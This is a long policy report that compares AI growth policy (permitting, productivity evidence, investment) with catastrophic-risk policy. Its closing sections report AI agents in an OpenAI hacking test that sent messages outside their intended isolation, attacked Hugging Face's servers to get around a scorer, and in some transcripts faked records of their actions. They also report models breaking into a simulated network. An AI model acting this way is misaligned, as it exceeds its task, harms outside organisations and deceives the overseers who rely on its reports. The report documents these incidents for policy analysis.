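# Economic policy for AI and policy for catastrophic and transformative AI risk: evidence, instruments and conflicts

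## Two policy goals that share the name of AI policy

Governments pursue two quite different goals under the name of AI policy. One is to get AI built and used faster, mostly by supplying electricity, transmission lines and skilled people. The other is to stop very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe, and to prepare for an economy that such systems transform. On December 3, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an act that speeds up federal approval of energy projects and other infrastructure. CBS News, in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, described it as the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades. A day later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on the most advanced AI models, all of which were still proposals.

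The gap between the permitting act and the AI bills shows how differently the two kinds of policy work, but it is weak evidence of what Congress values. The act came out of years of negotiation over a complaint that has little to do with AI, while the AI bills are a few months old at most. The act also covers renewable and fossil fuel projects whether or not a data center uses their power. Trump did not mention data centers at the signing (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*), though the White House had said that the act would allow more of them.

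### What each agenda tries to fix

The growth agenda aims to raise output by making AI easier to build and use, chiefly through power, transmission and talent. It assumes that companies already want to build and that slow approvals and scarce inputs hold them back. According to CBS News, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters the day before the signing that projects worth over a trillion dollars had funding lined up but were stalled by permitting. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the act could raise yearly growth by up to half a percentage point. Neenan cautioned that past growth estimates for other policies had not come true.

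The risk agenda is policy to prevent catastrophic harm from highly capable AI and to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or damage of comparable size. Legislators have used a much lower threshold. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, since revised, set it at a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The harm had to come from a model that helped develop a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

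The risk agenda tries to correct an externality, meaning that a developer does not bear most of the harm its model might do. The policy researcher Miles Brundage made this argument in *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, written before the second Trump administration had settled on an AI agenda. Brundage wrote that fierce competition leads companies to cut corners on problems they already know about. The market might solve this if companies had to pay for the risks they impose on everyone else, he argued, but liability law is unclear, and after the worst accidents nobody would be left to pay. For this last reason, supporters of the risk agenda want rules that apply before a model is released. Damages and fines come after the harm, and they require a working court and a company rich enough to pay.

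In October 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, described a "collective action problem" across the AI industry, MeriTalk reported in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He argued that voluntary promises are hard to sustain, even for a company that means them, because a company that puts safety first may fall behind one that does not.

The Trump administration is less convinced that existing law leaves a gap. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, pointed to existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws as part of the way to hold developers accountable. If those laws already make developers pay for the harm their models cause, much of the case for new rules no longer holds. That seems plausible when a company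 is hacked and its loss is known, but much less so when the damages would be more than any developer could pay.

| | Growth agenda | Risk agenda |
|---|---|---|
| What it tries to change | How quickly and cheaply people can build and use AI | The odds of a catastrophe, and how ready society is for transformative AI |
| Failure it corrects | Slow approvals; too little power, grid capacity and skilled labor | Harm that falls on people other than the developer |
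| What it regulates | A power plant, a transmission line, a data center's grid connection, a visa | A model and the company that develops it |
| Time scale | Years to build, longer to pay off | Months between models; some harms permanent |
| Sign of success | Higher output | Something bad that does not happen |

The row on what each agenda regulates is important because the difference lets officials do either job for years without thinking about the other. A permit for a transmission line is the same whether the data center it supplies answers questions for a hospital or produces the most capable model in the world. Where the electricity came from also makes no difference to the result of a safety test on that model.

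The two goals also involve different timescales. The permitting act limits the power of future administrations to revoke permits that earlier ones granted, which makes sense for equipment that has to run through several presidencies. In frontier policy, a month is a long time. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hashim and colleagues considered the biggest weakness of the bill they judged strongest to be the 18-month wait before most of its measures would start.

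Supporters of the growth and risk agendas disagree less about the size of the change AI will bring than their dispute suggests. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's main statement of the growth agenda, promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", which is more or less the definition of transformative AI. But the White House expected AI to complement people's work rather than replace it, and saw the revolution as a prize the country might lose to a rival. Supporters of the risk agenda ask what happens if a change of that size goes wrong.

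### Compute, training and inference

Both agendas depend on compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, which companies house by the thousand in data centers that need a great deal of electricity.

Training produces a model. Chips process enormous amounts of text, images or practice tasks, and software gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the results improve. Inference is running the finished model. Every answer to a user takes some compute, as does every step of a long task the model carries out by itself. Data centers handle both training and inference, as the Hindustan Times noted in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

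Both training and inference can make AI more capable. Brundage observed that computing power for running models can be used to serve more users and to put more machine thinking into very hard problems. A model that works on a problem for a week may solve what it could not solve in a minute. That problem may be how to build a better model. Developers call the use of AI models to build more capable successors recursive self-improvement, and much of the computing power for it goes into inference. Approving a data center "for inference" therefore does not determine what its owners will do with it.

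### Three things that people call acceleration

Arguments about whether to accelerate AI often remain unresolved because "accelerate" has three meanings. It can mean adding inputs: power plants, transmission lines, chip factories, data centers and the people to staff them. It can mean diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households. Or it can mean raising frontier capability, so that the best models can do things no earlier model could. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the frontier moves whenever a developer produces a better one.

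AI adoption and frontier progress can happen separately. A hospital that adopts a two-year-old model raises its output without advancing the frontier. A developer that finds a better training method advances the frontier with the chips it already has. If every laboratory stopped training new models tomorrow, firms would still need years to learn to use the current ones.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, says that the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models or tools but slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations. It blames distrust of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and reducing risk. Although the plan attacks red tape, this diagnosis implies that some safety standards could speed up adoption. Yet the plan's official summary calls first for the most powerful AI systems in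 the world, then for their application, and then turns to the electric grid, treating all three kinds of acceleration as parts of a single race.

Mike Sexton, an adviser at the think tank Third Way, came closer to separating the two goals in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, a memo from mid-2025. Sexton proposed that lawmakers "advance, protect, and implement": advance the state of the art, protect people from AI's dangers, and put AI to use in schools, medicine and government. "Implement" means diffusion. But "advance" includes easier permits for clean power and visas for foreign researchers as well as better models, so a reader who wanted the clean power but not faster frontier development would have to split that category.

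Opinion polls have the same defect. In September 2026, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing "too fast", the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some may have been thinking of models escaping human control, others of a chatbot in their child's classroom or a data center being built nearby. In an exit poll at the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show which one influenced voters.

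### From Bletchley to Paris to the Action Plan

Governments began to put both aims into the same documents in November 2023, when 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for a summit on AI safety. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and models that behave in ways their makers did not intend. Although the summit was called to address risk, the participants also addressed growth by agreeing that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

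A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept that emphasis, but the organizers of the third, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from it by widening the subject. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* page describes the Paris summit as building on the advances of Bletchley and Seoul, yet the closing statement, which CNW (2025) distributed, begins with digital divides and the United Nations' development goals. CSIS argued in *France's AI Action Summit* that the wide scope made consensus harder but helped France attract investors. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, the UK partly because it thought the statement did not give enough practical clarity on global governance.

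*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes the Paris summit as part of a broader turn away from safety. The G7 leaders' statement on AI and prosperity later that year does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Names and word counts are weak evidence of what governments do, and Kraus acknowledged that the British change might be mostly branding. The essay is stronger on causes. Trump's return to office explains a good part of the turn but not all of it, because France had already joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding European rules for general-purpose models. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral, that it did not want to burden.

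The American Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its best-known line is "Build, Baby, Build!", and it attacks regulation throughout. But it also includes research on how models work inside and how to control them, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and investment in defenses against biological threats. The risk agenda remained as a set of smaller items in a plan for winning the AI race.

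Kraus, writing in August 2025, did not foresee what the same administration would do the following year. In June 2026 it issued its order on voluntary model reviews and briefly used export controls to force the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, which Lau and colleagues called an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI. In October Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that Kupor helps lead. In one interview, Kupor discussed staying ahead of rivals, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and who should pay for data centers' electricity.

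### The main positions

Trump holds the first of four common positions, which is to build fast and regulate little. In September 2026 he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and to leave bad conduct to existing criminal and civil law, MeriTalk reported in *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Others would keep building but regulate frontier AI. Schiff wants binding federal oversight that does not weaken the United States against China. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of one of the three bills, hopes for "responsible AI innovation", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs.

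Other proposals would slow or stop frontier AI development. The mildest is pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September 2026, and the heads of rival laboratories agreed, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development, according to the Associated Press.

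The last position is opposition to the build-out for local, environmental or labor reasons, which need not involve any view about catastrophe. Crowell & Moring found that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November 2026. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes fought the permitting act. Labor's position is mixed. Unions supported that act, while labor groups criticized the June draft on frontier models because it would have suspended some state AI laws for three years. Some politicians hold several of these views. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development.

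## The evidence that AI raises output

The argument for the growth agenda has three parts: AI raises output when people use it, shortages of inputs such as electricity limit its use, and policy can supply those inputs at an acceptable cost. Each part needs its own evidence. For example, AI might make workers far more productive in a country where another power plant wouldn't raise output, because firms there have not worked out how to use the AI they can already buy. This section covers the first part, because the other two matter little if AI doesn't raise output. Economists have looked for the effect in single tasks, in firms and in whole economies, and it is harder to detect at larger scales.

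### From single tasks to the whole economy

Many forecasts of AI's effect on the economy start from Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when a group of tasks gets cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about those tasks' share of GDP times the average saving. If a country spends 2% of its income on bookkeeping and new software makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, the country can produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources and use the rest to make something else. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials together. Official statistics more often report labor productivity, which is output per hour of work.

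The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a working paper from 2024. Acemoglu started from an estimate that language models could speed up tasks making up 19.9% of the economy, and assumed that using AI would pay for only 23% of them within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of the economy. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments on workers and got 27% of labor costs. Labor is only a little over half of the cost of the work, so the total saving comes to 14.4%. The gain over ten years is then

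0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66%, which is less than 0.07% a year. Even this may be generous, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains in a summary of Acemoglu's argument, because the experiments mostly tested tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula and disputed almost everything that goes into it. They were hardest on the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognizes images, at the prices of the time, so it treats AI as if it will never get cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they recently had, firms would find it worthwhile to automate about half of those vision tasks within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also preferred a study that put the exposed share of tasks at around 60%, and they raised the labor saving to 40% by adding an experiment on programmers and counting later gains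 in one of the others. With labor's share of costs at 57%, they get

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068,

or 6.8% over ten years. That is about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The larger exposed share triples the result, the profitable share roughly doubles it, and the labor saving adds another half. Combining the lowest and then the highest inputs they found in the literature gave them a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

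A still higher estimate comes from misapplying the formula. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects from experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks that better models will let people produce 175% more. Multiplying 19.9% by 175.1% by 57% gives a gain of about 20% over ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour spends about 64% less time on each task, and using 64% in the formula reduces the gain to roughly 7%, close to what Aghion and Bunel found. The calculation also leaves out which tasks are worth automating.

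Anthropic used its model Claude to estimate how much time Claude had saved users on each task, and calculated that AI at its existing level could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the company cut this estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks Claude had failed, and cut it further to account for parts of a job that AI can't speed up. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in a high number, which makes the downward revision somewhat more persuasive than the original estimate. However, the original calculation assumed that models would stop improving.

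Several other forecasts lie between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts 42% of jobs as exposed but still forecasts a small effect. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* also accounts for likely adoption rates and the links between industries. Cunningham's (2025) collection of published forecasts includes an early one from Goldman Sachs, which applies to the ten years after adoption has become widespread.

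| Forecast | Extra growth, percentage points a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.07 | Total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | about 0.15 | Productivity |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.25 to 0.6 | Total factor productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) | Total factor productivity |
| Anthropic, revised | 1.0 to 1.2, before bottlenecks | Labor productivity |
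| Goldman Sachs | just under 1.5 | Labor productivity |

These calculations are more reliable for small changes than for large ones. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that ignores how tasks depend on each other. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who drafts twice as fast but still has to wait for client meetings, reviews and court dates. If drafting takes up half the lawyer's time, even instant drafting can at most double the number of cases. Economists call the slow steps "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarizes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As a result, the tasks that improve slowly hold back growth in the model, even when AI automates much of the production of both goods and ideas.

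Other omissions make the estimates too low. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's headline figure leaves out new kinds of tasks and the gains from making existing machines more productive. Aghion and Bunel left out AI's use in research. They thought this use could raise growth permanently, whereas cheaper production raises growth only until everyone has adopted the technology.

The estimates in the table span a narrower range than those in the public debate. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) compared Acemoglu's later figure of about 0.5% in total over a decade with a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of 10% to 20% growth every year. Amodei's forecast assumes something like transformative AI, and experiments on people working with today's models can neither confirm it nor rule it out.

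### Experiments on workers

The savings in these formulas come from studies of people at work. One of the best known took place at a US customer service firm that gradually gave its staff an AI tool that suggested replies in online customer chats. Some employees got the tool before others, so Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers with and without it over the same months. Aghion and Bunel report that productivity rose 14% in the first month and settled at about 25% after three months. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) reports that less experienced workers gained more. The study followed real work for months, which few experiments do, but it covers only one firm and a job in which many customers ask the same things.

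METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, got the opposite result with experienced programmers. Fortune reported that in early 2025 it recruited 16 developers, who expected AI to speed them up. They listed tasks from their own open-source software projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval was 2% to 39% longer, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown.

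The follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI now took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error include no effect. METR considered these numbers unreliable because developers had started to avoid the experiment. Some refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation further.

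METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by late 2025, and that its estimate was probably too low. That seems right, since the missing people and tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most. But their expectations are poor evidence of how much it helped, because the developers in the first trial expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. As the tools improve, the results of this sort of experiment will matter more, but the experiments will be harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

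The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviewed studies of AI's effect on output and found that gains usually ranged from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Some of this difference is expected, because researchers can choose a task that suits AI, while an employer has to get the whole job done. AI improves people's work on some tasks and makes it worse on others that look similar, a pattern researchers have called a "jagged frontier".

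### Adoption and productivity in 2026

AI can affect national output only if many firms use it, and for more than drafting emails. The main US source on business AI use is a Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a consultancy's page of Census figures, reports that the share had reached 24.6% by early October, up from 17.3% the previous November.

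Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged recent rounds of the survey and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 21% to 23% of firms with fewer than 20. Since most people don't work in tiny firms, the share of firms using AI understates how much of the economy AI reaches. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census study of the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers.

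Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", which immediately raised reported use. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence". Willison noted that results under the new wording were still to come.

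Other surveys find much higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Light use helps to explain this, since executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI made them 25% more productive in those hours, their weekly output would rise by about 1%, which few managers would notice. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is a little under half a percentage point a year, well above Acemoglu's estimate and far below Amodei's.

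US labor productivity has grown faster since late 2019 than it did before, but the timing isn't clear evidence that AI is the cause. Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). So in a year when many more firms adopted AI, productivity grew about as fast as it had over the previous several years. The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is annualized growth for a single quarter, and quarterly figures vary a lot.

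The economist Chad Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. The unusual rates at which people changed jobs and started businesses after the pandemic fit that timing better than AI does. Syverson (2026) thinks AI may be contributing by now, and checked whether industries that use more AI had sped up more. They had, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. It more than doubles in strength without retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI. Syverson admitted that leaving out one awkward industry is risky, and the test compares too few industries to settle much either way.

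Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the customer service study, is more confident. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he calculated that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the past decade, and argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The economist Alex Imas moved partway toward that view in March. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* had previously found no sign of AI in the national figures, but Imas changed that assessment after a large upward revision.

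Luck (2026), in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, doubts that the boom is real. Output per hour can rise because firms work their existing staff and equipment harder, which they can't do indefinitely. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of total factor productivity that removes this effect, and it grew only 0.07% in the year to March 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%. If that figure holds up, almost none of the year's gain came from better ways of working. One year of a measure like this is weak evidence, though, and Syverson found that total factor productivity followed the same pattern as labor productivity over the longer period.

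These figures raise some doubt about Acemoglu's estimate. Annual growth in output per hour has risen by about 0.7 percentage points, and Acemoglu expected AI to add 0.07. The estimate was too low if AI caused even a fifth of the rise by making work more efficient, rather than through spending on equipment, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Why gains depend on reorganization

Electricity is the usual precedent for a technology that took decades to show up in the statistics. Aghion and Bunel describe factories of the early twentieth century that still had the layout of water-powered mills, with one long shaft driving rows of similar machines. Replacing the source of power didn't change much. The gains came in the 1910s, after a delay of about thirty years, once small electric motors let each machine run by itself and owners could rearrange the factory around the work, which led to the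 assembly line.

Aghion and Bunel used that history for a second forecast. They estimated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 points if it matched computers in the United States around 2000. The size of those past booms is a reasonable guide to what a major technology can do, but their timing is less useful because the forecast depends on the chosen starting date. They counted thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and concluded that the gains were due about now, but counting from the first chatbots would put them in the 2050s.

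To use AI, a company has to train people, redesign its procedures and decide who checks the AI's work, but much of this doesn't appear in its accounts as investment. If the company pays ten employees to put up a building, statisticians count the building as output. If the same ten spend the year reorganizing the company around AI, statisticians count their wages as a cost and record no output. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first. Later, the reorganized company produces more goods with what looks like the same inputs, and measured productivity rises above true productivity. Syverson and two coauthors call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and found that for earlier technologies measured productivity could stay too low for well over a decade.

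The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity growth, but it is not evidence that AI raises output, because a technology that was never going to raise output would look much the same in its first decade.

Current surveys suggest most firms are still early in this process. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All had been through the bank's training program, so the typical small business is probably further behind. Among American workers, 41% used generative AI at their jobs in November 2025, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist.

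Better models would still raise output, because they add to the tasks AI can do and cut the cost of those it already does. In Hulten's formula, these changes increase both the share of the economy affected and the cost saving. But the economy benefits from the saving only after firms have reorganized their work to use the models. For the growth agenda, this means more computing power will help most where firms are already short of it, and much less where they are still working out how to use the models they have.

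### Investment ahead of returns

Companies' spending on AI has risen much faster than productivity, and much of the money is borrowed. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These companies' total exposure, including commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, is above $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

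The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when companies in the AI supply chain fund one another. For example, the chipmaker Nvidia has guaranteed the obligations of other firms in the chain. If one company then falls short, its suppliers and lenders lose money together. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), the Bank thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after recent falls, and depended heavily on AI producing the expected profits. The Bank also found that those falls had done limited damage so far.

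AI could raise national output even if AI shares crashed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* points out that customers may end up with most of the gains. If several developers sell similar models, competition pushes prices down, and the hospital or law firm that buys the service keeps the saving while the developer's investors lose money. A crash would be stronger evidence that data centers were being built too quickly. If demand turns out lower than expected, investors will have paid for them too early, and a financial crisis could undo some of the gains other businesses had made from AI.

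The investment boom also makes growth figures easy to misread. The Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but building a data center adds to GDP even if no one later puts it to good use. Strong construction and chip sales are therefore not evidence that AI has made other firms more productive.

### Rare, very large losses

In the same report, the Bank warned that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, and that these developments were making cyberattacks and operational failures a bigger threat to financial stability. None of the productivity estimates accounts for such risks. Hulten's formula multiplies a share of the economy by a typical saving, so a model that saves a thousand firms 10% of their costs counts as the same gain whether or not it could also help someone shut down a power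 grid. The experiments also leave these risks out. METR timed more than 800 programming tasks, which is useful for measuring programming speed but far too few to detect an accident that might happen once in a million tasks.

National statistics would show a catastrophe only after it happened. If AI had a 5% chance each year of causing one, there would still be an 81% chance of getting through four years without one, and the productivity data for those years would look the same as if the risk were zero. A fifth year without a catastrophe would add little evidence about the risk, so estimating it requires looking at what the models can do and how they behave.

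## The evidence for catastrophic and transformative risk

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on four claims: a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen; someone misuses the model, or it acts against its instructions; the safeguards fail; and the resulting harm is very large. The probability of a catastrophe happening in this way is the product of the probabilities of the four claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

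Suppose, purely for illustration, that those probabilities are 90%, 50%, 20% and 1%. Then the risk is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0009,

or about one in 1,100. If the last figure is 10% instead of 1%, the risk is ten times higher, while raising the first from 90% to certainty barely changes it. The last figure also has the least evidence behind it, so people who agree about everything models have done so far can still disagree enormously about the risk. Estimating the four figures separately can also mislead, because they are related. A model that is good at hacking is probably also good at getting past the software that should contain it.

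### What the models can do

The best evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from hacking tests, which researchers can run safely on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken in.

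Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

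The conditions favored the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although automated protection was running. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

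Biological weapons matter more to the argument for catastrophic risk because a pathogen could kill millions of people. But the evidence is weaker, since nobody can run the decisive experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that general-purpose models can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon. Their uncertainty may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the models. According to the report, it is also hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold people back.

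AISI's own testing went beyond written questions. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that models had helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of their reach. This makes it harder to dismiss the models as conversational search engines. Succeeding at such work is still some way from making a weapon, which requires materials, equipment and a series of steps that all have to work.

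### Models that act against their instructions

People have already misused AI for hacking. Engadget reported that an AI-powered attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Until 2026, the evidence that a model might do something similar without being asked came mostly from laboratory tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used, which the test's creators had not intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some agents with impossible tasks noticed other agents' activity on a shared service for installing software and used it to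 leave messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some became able to run their own code on its servers.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how to get around an automated scorer. They had worked out how to produce the secret strings, but assumed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never implemented that check.

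METR found no long-term plan against people in the agents' reasoning. The agents were trying to pass a test. But of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though they often recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to the text of METR's report posted on LessWrong. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes METR noticed were small tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

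According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was running with reduced safeguards. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The questions METR and OpenAI agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view.

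OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, and Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. AISI also found that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These counts aren't enough to calculate an incident rate, because companies disclose only what they notice and nobody has published the number of agent runs in which nothing went wrong.

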